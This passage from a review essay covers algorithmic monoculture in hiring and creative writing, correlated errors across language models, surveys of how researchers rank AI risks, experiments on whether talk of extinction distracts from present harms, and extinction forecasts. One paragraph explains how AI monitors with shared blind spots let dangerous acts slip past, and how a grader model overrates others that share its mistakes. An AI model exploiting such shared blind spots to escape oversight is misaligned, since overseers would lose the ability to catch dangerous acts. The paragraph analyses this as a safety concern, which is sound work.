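Monoculture can also hurt employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that hire in random order, each taking one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same list.

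The main result depends on two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on each list must be better on average than the second candidate on that list, so a second, independent ranking helps. Second, the firm that hires later must do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate, because a good candidate is more likely to be left.

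Write F for the expected quality of the first hire and S for that of the second, with A for the algorithm and H for human recruiters. S(AH), for example, is the quality of the second hire when the first firm used the algorithm and the second used recruiters. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm compares F(A) + S(AA) with F(H) + S(AH), since it is equally likely to go first or second. Recruiters win if the algorithm is only as accurate as they are, because a fresh look helps. The algorithm wins if it is nearly perfect. At some accuracy in between, the two sums are equal, and then:

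quality of both hires with the algorithm = F(A) + S(AA) = F(H) + S(AH)

quality of both hires with recruiters = F(H) + S(HH)

Since a weak rival helps, S(HH) is larger than S(AH), so the firms would hire better people if both used recruiters. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, each firm will choose it whatever the other does, and the two will still end up with worse hires. Neither firm considers that its own better pick leaves the other a poorer pool.

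The loss is small in the examples that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate. With three candidates and bell-curve errors, it can reach about 4%. With three firms and four candidates, the average quality of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under another standard model of ranking errors, monoculture has no effect, and an algorithm far better than the recruiters improves hiring even when everyone uses it. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a loss is possible without any sudden shock, but they don't show that it is common or large. They warn that such a loss could persist because nothing draws attention to it.

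### Markets with many employers

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extends the question to many firms with a fixed number of jobs and more applicants than jobs. The firms agree on what makes a good applicant but see only a noisy estimate of each person's quality. Applicants differ at random in which firms they prefer. In the resulting market, every firm has the same cutoff, and an applicant gets a job if at least one firm's estimate clears it. Under monoculture, all firms share a single estimate of each person, whereas firms that judge independently each make their own, so an applicant needs only the highest estimate to clear the cutoff.

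When firms in this model judge applicants independently, they hire almost exclusively the best applicants as the number of firms grows, as if they had perfect information. But this requires large overestimates to be very rare, as they are when errors follow a bell curve. Peng and Garg (2024) show in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* that if extreme errors are common enough, applicants get in because of an unusually high score they received by chance, and selection becomes a lottery.

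Applicants, on average, do better under monoculture, because anyone who clears the cutoff at one firm clears it at all of them and can take the job they like best. People who can submit only a few applications are also at less of a disadvantage, because applying to more firms doesn't give others more independent chances. But some strong applicants become more likely to end up without a job.

Because the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether employers share a ranking of candidates or use separate ones. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, make this their main reply to arguments like the ten-employer example. An employer with a post to fill keeps going down its list, so one firm's runner-up may be hired by the next firm. In their example with three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, a given candidate ends up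 jobless in 2 of 6 possible orders with a shared list and in 12 of 36 combinations with two separate lists, which is a third either way. The one-in-ten figure therefore measures failure on a screening test, and it measures lost jobs only if employers would rather leave posts empty than lower their standards.

Theorists have also worked out how bad the damage can get. Hedden and Raghavan report that if firms are free to choose between shared and independent methods, the total quality of hires is always at least half of the best achievable, and usually much closer to it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which derives a limit of this kind for a hiring market, concludes that monoculture there seems "to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare". Losing half would still be serious, so the reassurance depends on losses usually being much smaller.

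Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that an algorithm may never discover it underrated someone if it always favours the people who look best so far. In their simulations, with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, firms that began with separate information chose better people and learned more than firms that began with the same information. Hiring improved further when the researchers pooled the separate information in one shared system. A monoculture built from many algorithms could in principle beat both alternatives, but only if the algorithms really differ.

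### How often AI systems make the same mistake

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) was the first large audit of whether AI systems fail alike. It used records from 2020 to 2022 of nine commercial systems, from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, tested on eleven datasets of text, speech and faces. On one set of 2,000 speech recordings, the three systems tested failed on 22%, 26% and 47% of items. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed together on 2.7% of the recordings (0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472), but they did so on 12.9%.

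Improvements to individual systems did little for the people whom every system failed. When one company's system improved, on average only 10% of its newly correct answers were on items that both rivals got wrong, although such items made up 27% of its earlier errors. Toups and colleagues also compared AI models with dermatologists on images of skin disease. The dermatologists' successes and failures coincided more than the models' did, so using human judgment does not guarantee more varied outcomes. However, the models succeeded or failed together more often on darker skin than on lighter skin, while the dermatologists did not.

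Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise for language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models that were both wrong had picked the same wrong answer.

| Set of models | Questions for each model | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
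| 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or built on the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even across companies, but they can still fail together less often overall because they make fewer errors. For example, two models that each err on 20% of cases and share a quarter of their errors fail together on 5% of cases, while two that each err on 4% and share every error fail together on 4%.

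Random guessing is also a low baseline, because some wrong answers are tempting enough that people pick them independently. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. They had no human test-takers for comparison, so the figures show that models err alike, but not that they do so more than people.

A second opinion is less useful when models make the same errors. If fifteen models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of fifteen real models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Such shared errors make it much harder to build a better monoculture by pooling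 existing models.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, using 20 language models to score real résumés. When 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed their top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had chosen applicants independently at random, 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none. Some of the excluded applicants may have been a poor fit. Kim and colleagues then gave each firm one post to fill. As Peng and Garg had predicted, firms made worse hires when they all shared a single model, but successful applicants got jobs they preferred. The firms did best when they used the newest model from each company. Those models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy more than made up for this.

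### Four million job applications

The best field data on hiring come from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as attention and appetite for risk. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to pick out people who played like the employer's current staff. The company advised against 42% of applications on average, and employers were unlikely to look at those applications.

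Among the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four jobs, the models rejected about 10% for all four. If the four decisions had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the share would have been roughly 3%. Among people who applied to ten jobs, the models rejected 4% for all ten, far more than chance would produce, but that was only about 21 of 522 people.

Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies and found that rejections by different employers looked statistically independent. The contrast is suggestive, but the applicant pools differed. The experimenters wrote résumés of roughly equal appeal, whereas a real pool includes weak candidates whom any sensible employer would reject. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality,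 and they say they cannot tell whether the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well.

Part of the overlap also arises because applicants could play the games only once every 330 days. One poor performance could therefore affect their applications for most of a year, even if every employer used a different model. But when pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant was recommended by at least 52.

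The audit found clearer evidence of racial disparity. American regulators look for discrimination when one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's, by a statistically significant margin. With all jobs pooled, pymetrics passed this test, but about 11% of positions failed it for Black applicants when each position was tested separately. Those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. An auditor who merged all of the vendor's data, as New York City's guidance on hiring algorithms appears to recommend, would miss these failures.

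These data cover only one vendor and end just as ChatGPT appeared. They also record only the recommendation, so nobody knows how many of the rejected applicants stayed out of work. They confirm that a shared vendor and repeated rejection occur together outside the laboratory, but they don't measure how much harm this does.

### A narrower range of ideas

Monoculture might also make people think alike. In an experiment published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write very short stories, and gave some of them ideas from OpenAI's GPT-4. Readers found the AI-assisted stories more creative, especially those by less creative writers, but the assisted stories were more similar to one another. As in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, people who made sensible choices for themselves could produce a worse result collectively.

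All those writers used the same model. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked whether choosing a different one would help. They gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests, collected 50 answers per request from each model, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, where 1 means identical. Answers from the same model averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

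Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores lack a proper baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is bound to be low. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues still found the river in 80.5% of the 750 time metaphors they collected from 15 newer models.

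Neither team collected human answers for comparison, but Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that did. It found that models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did. The narrowing is therefore probably real, though smaller than the similarity scores suggest. It may also be easy to reduce, since Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied answers just by changing the prompt. The loss to society when its metaphors converge is unknown, and none of these experiments tests whether science or politics suffers.

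### The CrowdStrike outage

The harm from depending on shared software is easier to measure when the software stops working. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand.

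The CrowdStrike outage shows how much damage one supplier's mistake can do, but it is only an analogy for AI. The crashed computers had all received the same defective file, and everyone could see at once that they had failed. Language models from different companies share only some of their errors, and nothing alerts anyone when a model wrongly rejects an applicant. An AI failure would probably be less complete than the CrowdStrike crash but could last much longer before anyone noticed.

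The nearest AI equivalent is an outage at a supplier on which many organisations depend. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of HireVue. More than 60% of the 100 largest American companies used its hiring software in 2023. A long outage would delay hiring at thousands of employers, which would be a widespread nuisance. Automated trading offers a more worrying precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute mentions the Flash Crash of 2010, in which high-frequency trading programs probably played a part. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. The case supports both the fear that automated systems will react together and the hope that institutions can contain them.

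### Whether exclusion everywhere is a separate wrong

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that exclusion by a shared algorithm is a distinct moral wrong. They held that an arbitrary rejection by one employer usually isn't a serious wrong, because the applicant can try elsewhere, but that this option disappears when the same algorithm repeats the decision everywhere. The argument applies even without discrimination, since the people excluded may have nothing in common except a quirk that the algorithm penalizes.

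Creel has since developed the argument in a manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss. The argument relies on contractualism, the theory that an arrangement is wrong if someone affected by it could reasonably reject it. Creel argues that people whom every firm screens out could reasonably reject monoculture if a cheap alternative would reduce exclusion and not merely move it to others. Creel's preferred alternative is for each firm to add some randomness to its screening.

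Hedden and Raghavan reply that with a fixed number of jobs, any alternative only changes who is excluded. A human might read more people's applications, but that does little for someone who still doesn't get a job. This is a strong answer for hiring, but two systems that leave equally many people jobless can still differ in how many of them have a legitimate complaint. In Peng and Garg's model, the people whom monoculture excludes are more often ones whom firms would have hired if they had known the truth about them.

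The reply is much weaker where people aren't competing for a fixed number of places. Diagnosing one patient correctly doesn't prevent another from being diagnosed correctly, so if every hospital's software misses the same disease in the same people, more people go untreated. The same holds for fraud checks on benefit claims. The Dutch parents whom the tax authority wrongly accused could not apply to a different one. Creel and Hellman's claim is most convincing in fields like medicine and criminal justice, which Hedden and Raghavan leave to future work.

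Accepting the claim still wouldn't put monoculture above catastrophe. A terrorist who releases a pathogen wrongs his victims far more gravely than arbitrary exclusion does, so giving wrongs more weight than misfortunes of the same size might justify ranking exclusion above an accident, but not above terrorism. If people who are rejected everywhere deserve extra weight because they are badly off, so do the people a catastrophe kills.

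### From correlated errors to a ranking

A defender of the social-harms ranking can argue that monoculture already exists, that market forces encourage it, and that its harms may go unnoticed for years. The evidence supports the first two points fairly well. But ranking the harm by size requires an estimate of how much worse life becomes when errors coincide. The estimates so far are a modelled loss of a few per cent in hiring quality, thousands of repeated rejections in one vendor's records, and similarity scores for short texts, none of which can be compared with a number of deaths.

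Monoculture also makes catastrophe more likely, by the same arithmetic as in the ten-employer example. Suppose a developer uses three AI monitors to watch a powerful model, and each misses one dangerous act in ten. If their errors are independent, one dangerous act in a thousand gets past all three, but if they share the same blind spots, one in ten does. Kim and colleagues found a mild version of this when they used one language model to grade another. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked an answer correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. They note that a 2025 paper on AI oversight by Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

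People who fear misaligned AI therefore also have reason to worry about systems that fail alike. Their reason may be stronger, because a hundredfold increase in missed dangers matters most where a single miss could be fatal. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that licensing would lead to monoculture, that counts against licensing whether one ranks social harms or catastrophic risks first.

Some remedies require little effort. Kim and colleagues point out that leaderboards already hold the data needed to track which models err together. A hospital could use that data to choose a second diagnostic tool, and an AI developer could use it to choose a second monitor.

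## Surveys of what people rank first, and experiments on distraction

No common unit exists for comparing repeated rejections by hiring software with deaths in a pandemic, but in surveys people can make the comparison themselves. Their answers show how common it is to rank social harms above catastrophic misuse and misalignment. They are also relevant to the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms already under way.

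### What AI researchers worry about

The best-known survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues. About half of them, 1,345 people, judged how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. These five drew the most answers of "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

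- the spread of false information, 86%
- manipulation of public opinion, 79%
- dangerous groups making powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, 73%
- authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, 73%
- worsening economic inequality, 71%

Four of the five are social harms, but catastrophic misuse comes slightly ahead of inequality.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, according to its *FAQ*. University College London ran a larger one the same year. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 people who had published AI papers. They sorted 3,718 written replies to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" into categories. Only 3.4% of replies named existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude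 that researchers mostly see AI as "normal" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

The ranking depends heavily on how the team defined its categories. "Malicious use" could include both deepfakes and bioweapons, while alignment and control had their own category, with 4.0%. Power concentration received 3.9% and inequality 3.8%, so two of the harms that Narayanan and Kapoor stress ranked barely ahead of existential risk. Social worries together far outnumber worries about extinction, but the survey doesn't show that researchers rank inequality first.

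O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts survey for asking researchers to put a probability on extinction, which they say leaves no room for other concerns. That criticism is fair for the extinction question, but not for the survey's question about eleven scenarios. The two surveys' results are also compatible, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance, as the median AI Impacts respondent did, and still worry most about misinformation.

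Some respondents' rankings probably depend on their beliefs about the future. Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think so.

### Specialists in AI risk

AI risk specialists rank concentrated power close to the catastrophic dangers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 specialists about 24 risks between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each risk in their own field, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming the world carries on as now and once assuming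 it takes practical, cost-effective precautions. Everyone also chose the three risks, from any field, that concerned them most.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance with precautions | Chosen among top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
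| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. The three estimates of catastrophe differ by less than their margins of error. The 95% interval for power centralization, for example, runs from 12.1% to 24.8%.

"Catastrophe" also had a low threshold. It meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. Treating the first two thresholds as equivalent implies that a life is worth $100,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that the harm from authoritarian lock-in might be closer to that of 100 million deaths than one million.

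The precautions column roughly indicates how tractable each risk is. Participants expected precautions to cut the chance of catastrophe by about 44% for dangerous capabilities, 43% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 39% for power centralization. These figures don't support the idea that social harms are easier to reduce, but they are only weak evidence against it, because each participant imagined a different set of precautions and nobody estimated what they would cost.

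### The public and world leaders

In Britain, the public and AI researchers largely agree about everyday harms. O'Donovan and colleagues used a question from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey about how AI could have a negative impact on people's lives. Both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's next choice was worse customer service. A question about "people's lives" encourages answers of this kind, so the answers are weak evidence of where extinction would rank. The same team reports that when the Pew Research Center compared the American public with 1,013 AI experts in 2025, the experts were more optimistic, but both groups favoured more regulation.

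Ordinary Americans are sometimes less alarmed than specialists. In May and June 2026, a forecasting panel estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives medians of 62% for experts, 70% for "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), and 35% for the public. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and less often from deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

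The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, which draws on a survey of more than 1,300 leaders and experts, ranks "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th by severity over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. Because that category covers every kind of harm from AI, the ranking doesn't show whether respondents fear inequality or misalignment more.

All these surveys closed before the public alarm about AI in September 2026, so they cannot show whether it changed anyone's order.

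### Why different questions give different orders

When a survey asks how concerned people are about a harm, their answers combine how likely they think it is with how bad it would be. Grace and colleagues say their results cannot separate the two. Asking only about likelihood favours frequent harms. If AI progresses rapidly, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives about a 25% chance that two more of the largest economies will turn authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that an AI catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Democratic decline is more likely on these figures, but its expected loss is not necessarily larger.

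Asking people where additional effort should go can produce a third ranking. In the AI Impacts survey, 54% of respondents called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today. When asked about safety research in general, 70% wanted society to give it higher priority. The survey's definition of safety research ranged from research on existential risk to policy research on the public benefits of AI, and adding work on bias as an example made no detectable difference to the answers. The answers therefore don't show which kind of safety research respondents would fund first.

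Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how tractable each risk was, and say their priorities therefore reflect only perceived danger. Even so, the risks ranked differently depending on the question. Overreliance on AI came eighth among participants' top concerns but 20th by severity. One likely reason is that only specialists in a risk rated its severity, whereas any participant could choose it as a top concern.

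Nonresponse matters most when the results are close. About 7.6% of the researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues invited began the survey, and the analysis covers 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. If people who worry most about existential risk were half as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 6.6% instead of 3.4%, which is still small. Nonresponse could more easily change the top of the Delphi list. If people concerned about weapons and cyberattacks were one and a half times as likely to take part, their true share would be about 20% instead of 26.8%, and the risk might not rank first. Only 20% of the invitees whom Saeri and colleagues could track took part, and they warn that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried.

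Small changes in a questionnaire can have large effects on the answers. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The two events are nearly identical, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The second group had first estimated dates for four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, which may have changed how they thought about the rest. The wording also differed, so the effect of question order alone is unknown. Still, a gap of 69 years is good reason not to give much weight to a difference of two or three points between risks.

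### Experiments on distraction

If talk of extinction distracts people, those who have just read about it should worry less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 online participants, most of them American and the rest British. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in one newspaper's style so that differences in tone would not affect the result.

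As intended, the alarming headlines raised participants' belief that AI could cause an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment, belief that AI could cause such harms rose by 0.18 points.

One result in the second experiment pointed toward distraction, with participants who had read about extinction rating the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051) after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found a change of +0.11, indistinguishable from zero. Its reported p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.18 to +0.40, which rules out more than a small average drop. Strong distraction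 is therefore unlikely, at least straight after someone reads a few headlines.

However, the test leaves out most of what critics have in mind. A participant can rate both kinds of harm highly without giving anything up, but legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. The experiments also can't capture the effect of years of news coverage. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far in treating the result as proof that the distraction claim is false. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more narrowly that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

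Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Campaigners have also noticed this focus on immediate harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that harms to everyday life, such as lost jobs and damaged mental health, engage the public better than extinction does.

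This popular ranking is poor evidence of how large the harms are. When Hoes and Gilardi asked how significant each outcome would be if it happened, participants gave existential disasters about the same score as immediate harms. Either a ten-point scale is too short to separate human extinction from biased software, or participants weren't thinking about the size of the harm when they answered.

### Distraction in politics and funding

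Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, look for distraction outside the laboratory. They reconstruct the distraction argument from two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't yet exist. The second is that these effects distract from present harms.

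They find little support for the claimed effects. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but they have long been prominent in tobacco and energy policy too, where they usually played down the risks. Companies also respond to present harms that threaten their reputation. In February 2024 Google withdrew its Gemini image generator after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures.

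The evidence on legislation is the most relevant to priorities. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew, and that AI ethics organisations kept receiving funding. For example, the Ford Foundation gave $1.1 million to Gebru's institute, DAIR, in August 2023, three months after the extinction statement. But grants can take many months to arrange, so this one may reflect earlier priorities.

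Swoboda and colleagues answer the second premise by arguing that attention isn't always fixed, since worry about one danger can lead people to notice others. They accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing bias from training data may be a priority for someone concerned with discrimination but nearly useless to someone concerned with a rogue superintelligence.

Their conclusion that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported" is reasonable, but they haven't shown that the argument is false. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, and there are few examples. The best example in favor of the distraction argument is the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, where three of the four sessions on risks covered catastrophic ones. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers.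 Nobody knows what the summit would have discussed, or which bills California would have passed, if extinction had never become a public issue. Critics who blame extinction talk for weak rules on present harms therefore have the same difficulty proving the cause as researchers who blame AI for falling trust.

Proof that attention had shifted away from present harms would not show that the shift was a mistake. "Distraction" implies that present harms deserved the attention more, which is the point in dispute. The philosopher Huw Price objects on these grounds to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be to deserve attention, so anyone who wants to set it aside carries a heavier burden of proof. Price also thinks regulators should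 deal with present and future dangers together.

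## Extinction forecasts and the probability at which the ranking reverses

Price's principle does not specify how likely a disaster must be before it deserves attention. A policymaker applying it to AI needs to know how likely a catastrophe is, and how likely it would have to be to outrank inequality or loss of trust. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no one can estimate the first probability well enough to guide policy. The policymaker can calculate the second from estimates of how large the harms are and how well people can reduce them, without forecasting catastrophe.

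### The case against the forecasts

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government must be able to explain the probabilities it acts on, especially when it restricts people's freedom. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on it without seeing their evidence. They consider three ways of justifying an estimate of the probability of extinction by AI and reject them all.

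One way to estimate a probability is to generalise from similar past events, as a motor insurer does from the accidents of similar drivers. Forecasters call such a set of events a reference class. Choosing one always takes judgement, but in car insurance a different choice might change the estimate by only 20%. People have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI. None of these helps predict whether someone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

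Another way to estimate the probability is to calculate it from a model, as astronomers can for asteroid strikes. But AI risk depends on technical progress and on how governments respond to it, and nobody has a dependable model of either.

The remaining basis for a forecast is personal judgement, which a forecaster could justify with a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that judges can't use track records to identify people who exaggerate small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives an answer below 1%. Only about one question in a hundred has a true probability that low, and the penalty for overstating it is tiny, so luck on the other questions hides the difference in their scores. To be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead, a judge would need around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring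 rule and a trillion under another.

Those numbers exaggerate the difficulty, because a judge doesn't have to use an overall score. In the example, the events to which the cautious forecaster gives 1% happen about 0.5% of the time. A judge who looked only at those questions would need roughly 3,000 of them to notice the discrepancy, which is a lot but not hopeless. The reference-class objection also applies here and is more serious, because skill at predicting bank failures or volcanic eruptions may not carry over to predicting extinction.

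Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. One popular scoring rule infinitely penalizes anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages forecasters to choose the upper part of their range. But part of this supposed inflation is harmless. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should report the average, about 5%, which is the correct number to use in an expected-value calculation.

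### The 2022 tournament and later rounds

Their main evidence is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute paid 169 specialists and superforecasters to spend several months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less.

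How a question is asked can matter even more than who answers it. The blogger titotal recounts in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that the institute also surveyed college graduates, whose median probability for extinction by AI was 2%. When it gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X", the median fell to 1 in 30 million. Perhaps the lightning example lowered the answers, or perhaps people who have to answer in percentages rarely think of anything below 1%. At least one of the medians must be wrong by a factor of hundreds or more.

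Newer rounds mostly cover a lesser disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The expert figures for 2026 come from the panel that the Forecasting Research Institute questioned in May and June. The last row, from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), gives the median answer of four leading AI models.

| Forecasters (median) | Year | By 2050 | By 2100 |
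|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, tournament | 2022 | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, tournament | 2022 | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel | 2026 | 2% | 5% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | 2026 | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | 2026 | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 2026 | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' figure for 2100 was lower in 2026 than in 2022, although AI had advanced faster than most people expected. But the institute asked different people a slightly different question, so the drop may not mean that anyone became less worried. The AI models' forecasts for 2050 also vary, from 1.5% to 7.5%. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that nobody yet knows how quickly their accuracy falls as questions become more unusual.

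Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers, which partly test which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, and the specialists gave 8.6%. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor said that if anyone's forecasts deserved trust, it was the superforecasters', which now looks doubtful for the pace of AI. Across all 38 resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Accurate participants also gave neither higher nor lower estimates of long-term risk than inaccurate ones, so a forecaster who misjudged the pace of AI may still be right about its danger.

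### Replies to the critique

Defenders of forecasting point out that critics also use probabilities, but vaguer ones. Calling a risk "negligible" makes a claim about its likelihood, and readers will interpret the word differently. Two people who put the probability of extinction at 10% and at one in a million can at least agree in advance on which events would change their minds. If a major AI-enabled cyberattack occurs, they can also see who was more surprised by it.

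These defenders add that forecasters have done well on events with no obvious reference class. In December 2021, while commentators disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance at 34%. By 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion, they had raised it to 70%. The example supports the defenders' point only in part, because Russia had invaded neighbours before and the troop build-up was visible in satellite images.

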